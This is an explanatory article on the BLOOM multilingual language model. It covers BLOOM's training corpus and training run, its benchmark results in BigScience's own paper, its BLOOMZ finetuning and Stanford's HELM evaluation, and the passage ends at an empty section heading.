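# The BLOOM language model paper: benchmark results, outside evaluations and the debate over its performance

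## How BLOOM was built and released, 2021 to July 2022

BLOOM is a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. The research collaboration BigScience released it on 12 July 2022. It has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone who accepts its licence can download it, which was rare for a model of that size in 2022. People have disagreed ever since about how good it was. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, described its benchmark results as competitive. Outside evaluators, who tested mostly in English, ranked it below GPT-3 and OPT-175B, two models of nearly the same size, and BLOOM became known as weak for its size. English made up less than a third of its training text, so part of the disagreement is over whether those tests were a fair measure.

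### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. Multiplying those probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. To produce new text, the software picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats the computation. In *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, the French research agency CNRS compared the task to what a predictive keyboard does.

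The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. During training, the software runs the model on real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable next time. The loss measures the error as the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over many tokens. BLOOM's model card, the technical summary that accompanies the download, lists a final loss of 2.061 on validation text, which is kept out of training (BigScience, 2022). At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13 percent (a geometric average), from a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens.

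A model with only this training is a base model. Nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions, so it may well continue a question with three more questions. The way round this is to write a prompt whose most natural continuation is the answer. Here is a translation template from the journal version of the paper, BigScience Workshop (2024), *BLOOM*, with a French example in the blanks:

> What is the French translation of the sentence: The cat is asleep?

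This is a zero-shot test because the prompt contains no solved example. A one-shot prompt would put a different English sentence and its correct French translation before the question, and a few-shot prompt would include several such pairs. The model's parameters stay the same throughout and it has only the prompt to work from, so the wording matters. BigScience Workshop calls the formatting of examples a major factor in whether the method succeeds, and its evaluators wrote several prompts for each task. BLOOM is a base model. BigScience also trained it further on tasks phrased as prompts to produce BLOOMZ.

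### The project and its two yardsticks

OpenAI released GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English text, in 2020. Researchers could pay to send it prompts, but they could not download it or inspect its training data. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face and co-leader of BigScience, criticized this lack of access in an Associated Press story published by WHYY, *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists' concerns* (2022). He said OpenAI had described its sources broadly but had not explained how it filtered them or let outsiders see the processed text.

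Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 in size and announced it in May 2022, two months before BLOOM. It too was mainly English, and it was trained on public material such as Reddit discussions, US patents and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The Next Web noted that Meta supplied the full model only on request and for non-commercial use.

BLOOM is less than 1 percent larger than either, so a comparison among the three controls for size but not for training text, which differed greatly.

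BigScience grew out of talks between Hugging Face and two French supercomputing organisations, GENCI and IDRIS, according to BigDATAwire (2022). The workshop opened in May 2021. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to its releases. They came from 38 countries by BigScience Workshop's count, although the earlier release announcement, Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), put the figure above 70. Participants formed 30 working groups on topics from tokenization to law. Before BigScience, the only non-corporate group outside China developing large models of this kind was EleutherAI, a research collective whose biggest model had 20 billion parameters.

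GENCI and CNRS gave the project publicly funded computing time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face estimated the grant's value at €3 million and assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training effort.

BigScience's stated aims included releasing a multilingual model "with performance comparable to recently developed systems" and documenting how a large collaboration had made it. So it is reasonable to hold BLOOM to the standard of GPT-3 and OPT-175B, even though many of its supporters cared more about its openness.

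### What went into ROOTS

The training corpus, ROOTS, contains 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets. The following language mix comes from adding up the sizes in bytes that BigScience Workshop lists for every language.

| Part of ROOTS | Gigabytes | Share of bytes |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 485.0 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16.2% |
| French | 208.2 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175.1 | 10.8% |
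| 13 programming languages | 174.7 | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 79.3 | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 74.9 | 4.6% |
| 13 languages of the Indian subcontinent | 71.3 | 4.4% |
| Vietnamese | 43.7 | 2.7% |
| Indonesian, Catalan, Basque and Traditional Chinese | 40.9 | 2.5% |
| 22 African languages | 0.4 | 0.03% |

Describing the corpus as covering 46 languages is therefore generous, since four natural languages and computer code make up about 81 percent of it. The 22 African languages, nearly half of the 46, make up 0.03 percent, and more than half of that is Swahili. The smallest entry, Chitumbuka, is about 170 kilobytes, the length of a novella, which is probably too little for a model to learn much of the language.

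The table's byte counts also overstate how much text there is in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese relative to English or French. In the standard UTF-8 encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, while characters in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese take two or three.

ROOTS has no German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Italian section, though all have many speakers, because BigScience's choice of languages depended on who took part as well as on speaker numbers. The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers to work on them. On the advice of language communities, they then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the languages of India and its neighbours. After that, any group of three or more fluent participants could add a language if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding how the project processed them.

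OSCAR, a collection of web pages from a February 2021 crawl, was the largest source and supplied 38 percent of the corpus. Participants identified another 252 sources by hand, many of them at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The code came from GitHub.

When filtering its training data, BigScience defined high-quality text as text "written by humans for humans", whatever its content. Developers more commonly treat text as high quality if training on it raises test scores. BigScience used its filters to remove things like spam, search-engine filler and garbled extractions, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language. This approach is defensible, particularly since BigScience cites cases in which cruder filters had removed text by gay or Black writers along with the pornography they targeted, but nobody tuned it to get the best benchmark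 results.

The tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, also had to serve all these languages. GPT-3 and OPT-175B both used one that OpenAI had built for English. BigScience made its own, with a vocabulary large enough to avoid splitting words in other languages into too many pieces. It aimed to use at most 10 percent more tokens than a single-language tokenizer would. On the test sentences, BLOOM's tokenizer used 11 percent fewer tokens for French, the same number for English and 9 percent more for Hindi, but it missed the target for Arabic, with 13 percent more.

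### The training run

BLOOM is a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and nearly every other large language model of the period. Text, in numerical form, passes through 70 layers in sequence, and each layer recombines information from each token and the tokens before it. The model can take in 2,048 tokens at a time. In *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, Hugging Face's engineers called the architecture "very similar to GPT3" with a few additions. BigScience had chosen these additions after pilot experiments with smaller models.

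The main run used 384 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), with 32 more in reserve. BigScience Workshop reports that the run took about 3.5 months and 1,082,990 hours of computation. The release announcement dates it from 11 March to 6 July 2022, or 117 days. These figures are roughly consistent, since 384 GPUs running continuously for 117 days comes to about 1.08 million GPU hours.

ROOTS amounts to about 341 billion tokens, and the original plan was to go through it once. While the run was under way, new research on how to balance model size against training text suggested that large models needed more data. BigScience responded by training on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion. (Reports from July 2022 usually give a rounded 350 billion.)

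The engineers had earlier spent months on a 104-billion-parameter trial model whose loss kept diverging, and they described the result as a complete failure. They attributed this to a 16-bit number format that cannot represent large values. The final run used a different 16-bit format with a much wider range, which the A100 processors supported, and it was fairly uneventful. One or two processors failed each week and spare machines took over. The loss jumped only once, then recovered. A visible breakdown in training is therefore unlikely to explain BLOOM's later scores.

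| | BLOOM |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion |
| Layers | 70 |
| Training tokens | 366 billion |
| Hardware | 384 A100 GPUs |
| Duration | about 3.5 months |
| Computation | 1.08 million GPU hours |

BigScience also trained five smaller versions, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. These were easier to run than the full model, whose parameters alone fill 329 gigabytes. Wolf told users that they would need eight of the larger A100 processors, or a lot of ordinary memory and some patience, according to InfoQ's *BigScience Releases 176B Parameter AI Language Model BLOOM* (2022). Anyone was free to test BLOOM's performance, and those without the hardware could rent a machine for around $40 an hour.

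### What people expected in July 2022

Much of the coverage assumed that BLOOM would perform about as well as GPT-3. The Next Web wrote that it "promises a similar performance to Silicon Valley's leading systems". Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch, quoted in FOSSlife's *BLOOM*, reported that BLOOM's makers claimed the model was "as powerful as OpenAI's GPT-3". Christopher Akiki, a BigScience researcher at Leipzig University, said the project had dealt with ethical concerns "without compromising on performance or scale".

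CNRS said that mixing languages in training, as was done for BLOOM, "often yields better results than monolingual models". Teven Le Scao, who co-led the training, told VentureBeat that BLOOM would be "a strong platform for coding applications" because code made up a significant part of its data. According to Hugging Face, BLOOM was the first model with more than 100 billion parameters for almost all of its languages, including Spanish, French and Arabic. In the same announcement, Hugging Face promised that the model's capabilities would "continue to improve" as the workshop kept experimenting.

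Not everyone expected BLOOM to match other large models. The Next Web's article concluded that it "isn't likely to compete with those built by Big Tech", which is hard to reconcile with the article's opening. TechTalks' *BLOOM can set a new culture for AI research* thought that, judging by the figures, BLOOM looked much like GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and that it mattered because of the organisation and process behind it. The article considered OpenAI's paid service better suited to companies building products, and expected a compact model trained for one task to be more efficient than a huge general one. Even The Algorithmic Bridge's *BLOOM Is the Most Important AI Model of the Decade*, the most enthusiastic headline of the month, based its case on open science and the project's ethical values.

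The articles in The Next Web, VentureBeat and TechTalks contained no benchmark scores. The expectation that BLOOM would match GPT-3 seems to have come from its parameter count, its similarity to GPT-3 and the confidence of the people who had built it. InfoQ reported that preliminary zero-shot results were comparable to those of similar models and that evaluation was still under way, but it gave no numbers.

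BigScience withdrew most of the early zero-shot results it had published on the model card. It replaced them with a warning that they "were not correct" and that the project's own evaluation working group had not approved their release. The remaining zero-shot scores on the card compare BLOOM with OPT-175B on a single test of Python programming.

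## What the BLOOM paper reported, November 2022 to June 2024

BigScience published its first full set of results in November 2022, four months after releasing the model. It submitted a journal version in May 2023, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in June 2024. In both abstracts, BigScience claims "competitive performance on a wide variety of benchmarks", with stronger results after multitask finetuning, but the supporting results changed considerably between the two versions.

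In 2022, BigScience wrote that zero-shot scores were near chance for all the base models it had tested. In the journal version, it instead described BLOOM and some of its rivals as well above chance on two English tasks. The translation results changed more. In the 2022 table, BigScience averaged zero-shot scores over BLOOM models of several sizes, and the best prompt for English to French averaged 5.19 BLEU (a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation). The full 176-billion-parameter model scored 21.96 with the same prompt, but the table showed this only as the top of a range. The 2022 averages made BLOOM look much worse than the journal version did, because BigScience reported the full model separately in the later version.

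Neither version of the paper includes GPT-3 among its baselines. BigScience lists ten models or model families, including OPT, OpenAI's code model Codex and several open models from EleutherAI. GPT-3 appears beside BLOOM only in a chart that the journal version reproduces from HELM, Stanford's comparison of language models. In July 2022 the press had expected BLOOM to match GPT-3, but BigScience's own experiments could not show whether it did.

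### How the tests worked

Volunteers wrote several prompts for each task before BLOOM's release, and other participants reviewed them for clarity and consistency. Nobody revised the prompts based on how well models did with them. For each English classification task, BigScience drew five prompts at random and gave the same five to every model.

BigScience left its prompts untuned to measure what a new user could expect, rather than the best result achievable through trial and error. Tuning would also have required solved examples, which zero-shot tests are meant to exclude. This approach probably lowered BLOOM's scores, along with those of the rival models that BigScience tested itself. BigScience copied other rival scores from earlier papers, including those for code, so there is no assurance that these were lowered in the same way.

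On classification tasks, the model does not write an answer. The software takes a fixed set of possible answers $Y$ and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability after the prompt $x$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer $y$. For a yes-or-no question, the model's answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" is the more probable continuation. A model is not penalized for rambling or for answering in the wrong language, but it can still do badly if it gives "yes" the higher probability after almost any question. In translation and summarization, the model has to write its answer, and rambling greatly lowered scores.

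### English classification

SuperGLUE is a collection of English language-understanding tasks. BigScience left out the ones that needed the most computation and plotted results for six. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and WSC asks what a pronoun refers to. CB, Ax-b and Ax-g test whether one statement follows from another. (A seventh task, RTE, is on the list of those used but not in the plots.)

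BLOOM was generally behind OPT-175B in the zero-shot setting. With one solved example in the prompt (one-shot), it was ahead on Ax-b, CB, WSC and WiC and level on the other two tasks. BigScience Workshop concludes from the one-shot scores that "multilinguality does not limit performance of BLOOM on English-only tasks", and adds that this holds in the zero-shot setting.

That conclusion does not follow, because the evidence is one-shot and the zero-shot results in the same section mostly favour OPT-175B. The one-shot lead is also weaker than it sounds. BigScience reports performance well above chance only on BoolQ and CB, although it sees "some signal" for BLOOM on Ax-b and Ax-g. Average scores on WSC and WiC hover around chance, so a lead on either could easily be noise. CB is therefore BLOOM's only clear win on a task where the models performed well above chance.

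Scores on these tasks rose only very slightly with model size in both the BLOOM and OPT families, and models below about 2 billion parameters showed no signal at all. A test that barely separates a 3-billion-parameter model from one with 176 billion is unlikely to detect a moderate loss in English performance from multilingual training. BLOOM and OPT-175B also differ in much more than their mix of languages, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of multilingual training. The results are compatible with multilingual training having reduced BLOOM's English performance by a fair amount or not at all.

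BigScience suggests that BLOOM gained more than OPT from a solved example because a longer prompt makes it clearer which language to use. The translation results give this guess some support.

### Translation and the choice of prompt

The main translation test was WMT14, a set of news sentences from 2014. BigScience tried four prompts on the full model.

| Prompt, English to French | Zero-shot BLEU | One-shot BLEU |
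|---|---:|---:|
| "If the original version says … then the French version should say" | 21.96 | 34.22 |
| "Given the following source text … a good French translation is" | 15.38 | 36.39 |
| "English: … = French:" | 14.91 | 27.83 |
| "What is the French translation of the sentence …?" | 7.90 | 32.55 |

The plain question at the bottom is probably what most people would type, and its zero-shot score was about a third of the best prompt's. Adding one solved example closed most of the gap. BLOOM translated competently but scored well below M2M-100, a model Meta trained specifically for translation, which scored 43.8. BLOOM did worse with Hindi, where its best one-shot scores were 14.49 translating from English and 25.80 translating into English.

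Bawden and Yvon (2023) greatly expanded these tests in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*. Both had contributed to BLOOM, so their study was not independent. They ran seven prompts on five sizes of BLOOM, and larger models scored much higher. The average one-shot score from English to French was 3.6 for the smallest model, 10.1 at 1.1 billion parameters, 25.9 at 7.1 billion and 32.6 for the full model.

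The researchers also ran a language detector over the output. Zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt, 509 of BLOOM's 2,507 translations into Hindi were not in Hindi, and most of those were in English. A single solved example cut the number to 76. For French, it fell from 189 of 3,003 to 44. So an example does help BLOOM produce the right language, at least when generating text. More examples brought further gains, but these were already shrinking between two and five examples.

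### When BLOOM did not stop

The other common fault was over-generation, in which BLOOM kept writing after it had produced a translation. In one example from Bawden and Yvon, BLOOM translated a French sentence about a Wi-Fi doorbell into English, then added an equals sign and a Spanish version, followed by German and Italian ones. This is reasonable behaviour for a base model, since translations into more languages are a plausible continuation of a prompt in the form "French: … = English:".

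This lowers BLEU scores sharply because BLEU measures the share of words and short phrases in the output that also occur in the reference. If fifty unwanted words follow a perfect ten-word translation, only 10 of the 60 words match, or 17 percent.

DiaBLa, a set of informal written dialogues between English and French speakers, shows how large the effect can be. In one-shot translation from English to French, BLOOM scored 5.7 BLEU. The same outputs scored 37.6 after the evaluators cut each one at the first line break or at the start of the next "= language:" pattern. A reader who saw only the first score would conclude that BLOOM could hardly translate casual dialogue into French.

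Bawden and Yvon applied the same cut to OPT, using the 66-billion-parameter version rather than OPT-175B. These are their one-shot scores:

| Test | BLOOM, as written | BLOOM, cut | OPT-66B, as written | OPT-66B, cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WMT14, English to French | 27.8 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 22.3 |
| WMT14, French to English | 34.6 | 38.2 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| WMT14, Hindi to English | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
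| DiaBLa, English to French | 5.7 | 37.6 | 15.5 | 20.7 |
| DiaBLa, French to English | 12.1 | 41.4 | 12.1 | 37.6 |

OPT had the same fault. On DiaBLa from English to French, though, the cut turned a clear OPT lead into a clear BLOOM lead. After the cut, BLOOM led OPT in every one-shot comparison and in every zero-shot comparison except DiaBLa from French to English, where OPT scored 36.8 to BLOOM's 22.9. BLOOM's advantage was much smaller from French to English than from English to French, as one would expect, since OPT was trained mainly on English.

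The trimmed score is the better measure of BLOOM's ability in French. The untrimmed score reflects the text people get when they paste a prompt into the model, although a developer can add a stopping rule in a few lines of code.

### From French to Yoruba

Flores-101 contains the same sentences in 101 languages, which let BigScience test many more language pairs. The scores below are one-shot and use a variant of BLEU that counts pieces of words, so they are not comparable with the WMT14 scores. The M2M-100 model here is a small version with 615 million parameters.

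| Direction | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Arabic to English | 40.3 | 25.5 |
| Spanish to French | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |

BLOOM translated well between languages with a lot of text in ROOTS, its training corpus. It beat the small M2M-100 on most of those pairs, as would be expected of a general model nearly 300 times larger. AlexaTM, a 20-billion-parameter multilingual model from Amazon, scored 50.7 from English to French, but its prompt included 32 example translations.

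A score of 1.3 for translation from Swahili to Yoruba means that the output was useless. BigScience Workshop attributes this to a lack of training text, which it puts at under 50,000 tokens for each language. That figure cannot be right, because its own list of languages shows 236 megabytes of Swahili and 90 megabytes of Yoruba. At the ROOTS average of about 4.7 bytes per token, that is roughly 50 million tokens of Swahili and 19 million of Yoruba. The percentages on the Hugging Face model card lead to similar figures, about 70 million and 20 million. "Thousand" may be a slip for "million", but Bawden and Yvon repeat it.

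Swahili and Yoruba were both still tiny parts of the corpus, so scarcity remains a plausible explanation for part of the failure, but it does not explain why their results differed so much. BLOOM translated Swahili into English well and English into Swahili with mediocre results, but it failed on every pair involving Yoruba. M2M-100, which was trained specifically for translation, failed on the same pairs, so the difficulty seems to lie mostly with Yoruba.

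ROOTS officially contains no Italian or Galician, but BLOOM translated from both quite well, scoring 31.4 from Italian to French and 33.8 from Galician to French, a few points below M2M-100. Both languages resemble others that BLOOM was trained on in large amounts. ROOTS also contained some Italian under other labels. Niklas Muennighoff, a BigScience researcher, estimated it at 0.33 percent of the corpus, more than fifteen times the share that the model card gives for Swahili. The official list of 46 languages therefore doesn't reliably show which languages BLOOM could handle.

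### Summarization and code

For summarization, BigScience used WikiLingua, a set of how-to articles with short summaries, and asked the models to summarize each article in its own language. It tested them one-shot in nine languages and scored the results with ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. BLOOM did better than OPT-175B, and larger BLOOM models did better than smaller ones. But OPT-175B was a weak baseline because it was trained mainly on English, and BigScience plotted no competing multilingual model.

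In the code test, HumanEval, a model writes short Python functions, and each one is run against a set of checks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes, and pass@100 is the chance that at least one of a hundred does.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.62% | 15.74% | 27.74% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 7.73% | 17.38% | 29.47% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 15.4% | 25.6% | 41.2% |
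| BLOOM, 176 billion | 15.52% | 32.20% | 55.45% |
| BLOOMZ, 176 billion | 12.06% | 26.53% | 48.44% |
| Codex, 679 million | 16.22% | 25.7% | 40.95% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.81% | 46.81% | 72.31% |

BigScience Workshop calls BLOOM's performance similar to that of "similar-sized" GPT models trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's mainly English corpus, which has about the same proportion of code as ROOTS. But the largest of those models, GPT-NeoX, is about a ninth of BLOOM's size. The two scored about the same with one attempt per problem (pass@1), so BLOOM's extra parameters made almost no difference there, though it scored much higher with a hundred attempts. Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on code, matched BLOOM's pass@1 with well under 1 percent as many parameters.

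BLOOM was far better at code than OPT-175B, a model of equal size for which the model card lists a pass@1 of 0.0. But BLOOM was not the strong coding platform that Le Scao had predicted.

### What finetuning changed

In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe how BigScience turned BLOOM into BLOOMZ. They assembled xP3, a collection of tasks in code and the 46 languages of ROOTS, with every task phrased as an English prompt. They then trained BLOOM on up to 13 billion more tokens, under 4 percent of what it had already been trained on. This training adjusted the model only on the answers and weighted each answer equally regardless of length, so that translations did not outweigh one-word replies.

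The team kept some kinds of task out of training and tested the models on them zero-shot. In XNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XWinograd, it must work out what a pronoun refers to, and in XCOPA and XStoryCloze it must choose the more sensible continuation of a short text. BLOOM averaged close to chance on these tasks. The table gives average accuracy across languages, with English prompts, for BLOOMZ and mT0, which the team made in the same way from Google's multilingual model mT5.

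| Test | Chance | BLOOMZ, 176 billion | mT0, 13 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XNLI | 33% | 53.0% | 48.2% |
| XWinograd | 50% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| XCOPA | 50% | 72.5% | 81.4% |
| XStoryCloze | 50% | 81.7% | 82.0% |

These are big gains from a small amount of training. When Sutawika and colleagues finetuned BLOOM on English tasks alone, its sentence completion score in other languages still rose by more than 50 percent. English tasks cannot have taught it Hindi or Vietnamese, so BLOOM must already have learned a good deal of those languages. Its near-chance scores came largely from failing to treat an untuned prompt as a task, which is also a reason to distrust its zero-shot SuperGLUE scores as a measure of what it had learned.

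mT0, with less than a tenth of the parameters, was well ahead of BLOOMZ on two of the four tests and about level on a third. The team attributed this to mT0's different architecture and training objective, and to its longer pretraining, on 1 trillion tokens compared with BLOOM's 366 billion. BLOOMZ also still depended on English instructions. Its XNLI score fell from 53.0 to 40.4 percent when people translated the prompts into the language being tested. Adding machine-translated prompts to the training raised this to 43.9 percent but lowered the score with English prompts by about 4 points. Finetuning also reduced performance on code, with pass@1 falling from 15.52 to 12.06 percent.

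BigScience also finetuned two of the smaller BLOOM models to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can compare texts. The 7.1-billion-parameter version set records on several multilingual tests. On one classification test it scored 59.3 percent in Arabic, compared with 51.4 percent for the best competing model. In English it scored 69.7 percent, below the 72.1 percent of a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Most of the competing models were far smaller, and the comparison did not include the full BLOOM model.

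In a last experiment, BigScience trained simple classifiers to read grammatical features, such as tense or number, from BLOOM's internal representations of sentences in 17 languages. Surprisingly, the classifiers did better with the 1.7-billion-parameter model than with the full one in 15 of the languages. In Chinese, the smaller model scored 0.66 and the full one 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores are averages over all of a model's layers, 24 in the small model and 70 in the large one, so they may depend more on where each model stores grammatical information than on how much it has. The full model also translated much better than the smaller BLOOM models, which makes it unlikely that it had learned less grammar.

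## What outside evaluators found, 2022 and 2023

BigScience had not tested GPT-3, but a group at Stanford University tested both GPT-3 and BLOOM and published the results in November 2022, the same month as the BLOOM paper. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 30 models from 12 organisations on a shared benchmark called HELM. Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests, and the average model had results on only 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios. The Stanford group raised that average to 96 percent.

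### How HELM worked

HELM has 16 core scenarios, all in English. A scenario is a task in a particular setting, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. HELM scores models on up to seven metrics per scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, social bias, toxic language and efficiency. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness and fairness are accuracy on altered text, with typos for robustness and changes of dialect for fairness.

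Each prompt usually contained five solved examples, and the evaluators kept the same five for every question in a test. They ran each test three times, with a different set of examples each time, to see how much the choice mattered. They wrote short, generic instructions and did not tune them to any model. Five examples should have suited BLOOM better than BigScience's zero-shot tests did.

To rank the models, Liang and colleagues used a win rate:

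$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{comparisons the model wins}}{\text{all its comparisons with other models}}$$

One comparison pits two models against each other on one scenario. Here is an invented example with three models and two scenarios:

| | Questions | Sentiment | Average | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 60 | 95 | 77.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Model B | 59 | 94 | 76.5 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
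| Model C | 20 | 96 | 58.0 | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Models A and B differ by one point on each test, but A's win rate is three times B's. Model C ranks above B even though it scores very poorly on questions. A win rate therefore shows the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them, and a low rank for BLOOM could come from many narrow defeats or a few large ones.

### Tenth of 28

The chart that BigScience Workshop reproduced from HELM covers 28 models and leaves out OpenAI's code models. The same ten models lead on accuracy, robustness and fairness, in different orders:

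| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy rank | Robustness rank | Fairness rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InstructGPT davinci v2 | 175 (estimated) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNLG v2 | 530 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic-LM | 52 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| OPT-175B | 175 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Cohere xlarge | 52 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| J1-Jumbo | 178 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 175 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| GLM-130B | 130 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| OPT-66B | 66 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
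| BLOOM | 176 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

BLOOM came tenth for accuracy, below GPT-3, OPT-175B and OPT-66B, which has well under half as many parameters as BLOOM. In the text, Liang and colleagues describe BLOOM and J1-Jumbo as the bottom of the top ten, but the chart puts J1-Jumbo sixth. Either the text or the chart may reflect an earlier set of results. BLOOM is ninth or tenth in both.

BLOOM, like the rest of the top ten, had an accuracy win rate above 55 percent, so it won more comparisons than it lost. This was a modest achievement, because 17 of the 18 models below it had 20 billion parameters or fewer. The other was YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex, and the only one of the 11 models with more than 50 billion parameters that BLOOM beat.

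BLOOM's rank below GPT-3 and the two OPT models is more informative than its rank against InstructGPT and Anthropic-LM, because the first three were base models like BLOOM. InstructGPT and Anthropic-LM had been further trained to follow instructions. BLOOMZ would have been a closer match for those two, but it was not among the models tested.

BigScience Workshop interpreted the chart more favorably, calling BLOOM "roughly on par" with earlier English-only models, including GPT-3 and J1-Grande, while acknowledging that it was behind OPT. BLOOM did rank between GPT-3 and J1-Grande. But J1-Grande, in eleventh place, has 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as BLOOM, so performing at its level is not a strong result.

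Liang and colleagues tested BLOOM only in English and remarked that it "generally underperforms on other scenarios given its multilingual training". This is a reasonable guess, but HELM's results cannot confirm it, because nobody ran the same scenarios in French or Arabic, where BLOOM might have beaten the models above it. When Bommasani, Liang and Lee of the Stanford group announced the benchmark in *Language Models are Changing AI*, they listed languages beyond English first among their examples of what the first version lacked.

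### Where BLOOM did better

The remark about underperformance comes from a passage on an exception, the IMDB test, which asks models to judge whether a film review is positive. BLOOM got about 95 percent right, close to the best score of 95.5. But IMDB was an easy test. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, scored 94.8 percent, and a model with 7.5 billion also scored around 95.

BLOOM was badly calibrated on the same reviews. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that is right 95 percent of the time has little room to be overconfident, so nearly all of that gap must be underconfidence. This implies that BLOOM gave its answers an average probability of only about 60 to 70 percent. A developer who used those probabilities to send uncertain cases to a human would send far too many.

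CivilComments, which tests whether a model can tell if an online comment is toxic, gave a more useful result. Guessing scores 50 percent. BLOOM scored about 61 percent, level with Anthropic-LM and TNLG v2 and behind only InstructGPT at 66.8. OPT-175B scored 50.2, and GPT-3 got at most 53.2. BLOOM was the only openly downloadable model above 60 percent, but it still misjudged almost four comments in ten, which makes it of little practical use as a moderator.

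BLOOM also rose to fifth place for both robustness and fairness. Both metrics use a model's worst result across altered versions of each question, so it gets credit only for answers that stay correct in every version. BLOOM beat GPT-3 on both metrics and OPT-175B on robustness. Some of those models' lead in accuracy therefore came from answers that a few typos or a change of dialect could make wrong. On the remaining metrics, BigScience Workshop describes BLOOM as average for bias and slightly more toxic than average in English.

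HELM also measured plain prediction of English text, with no task attached. The score is in bits per byte, which is the model's loss divided by the length of the text in bytes, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $B$ is the number of bytes in the text, and lower scores are better. BLOOM was consistently among the best five models on three collections: the Pile, a set of tweets, and a corpus of English from several countries. The other four, which did not include GPT-3, were OPT-175B, OPT-66B, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

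This result suggests that BLOOM was not simply bad at English. But Liang and colleagues found that a model's bits per byte on the Pile, a measure of how well it predicts text, was a poor guide to its accuracy on the core scenarios. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was also in the top five for predicting text in this test but came 18th for accuracy.

### How much the prompt mattered

The Stanford group also varied the wording of some prompts. One test was the open-book version of NaturalQuestions, in which the model answers a question from a supplied passage. With one variant of the prompt, Anthropic-LM scored 67.3 percent, while BLOOM fell from about 60 percent to 8.5 percent. The researchers suspect that some prompts interact badly with a model's tokenizer, though they did not establish that this happened to BLOOM.

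The choice of solved examples also affected scores. GPT-3 scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 on that test with three different sets. BLOOM's scores varied less. Like most of the models, it had a median spread of under 3 points across scenarios.

For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can show the model all the options and ask for a letter, or score each option separately and pick the most probable. On three of the tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, asking for a letter worked worst for five of the six models compared, including BLOOM, but best for Anthropic-LM. HELM's example prompt for MMLU uses the letter method.

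Because the benchmark is so sensitive to prompts, the three places between GPT-3 and BLOOM are weak evidence that GPT-3 was better. BLOOM's position near the bottom of the large models is better supported, since it is based on 16 scenarios and one unlucky prompt would not produce it. But every model got the same generic prompts, and nobody knows how they would rank if each had its best one.

Bommasani and colleagues called their findings a snapshot, and it soon went out of date. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a lighter version of the benchmark, included GPT-4 and Llama 2 but not BLOOM, OPT-175B or GPT-3 (davinci).

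### Scores from rival developers

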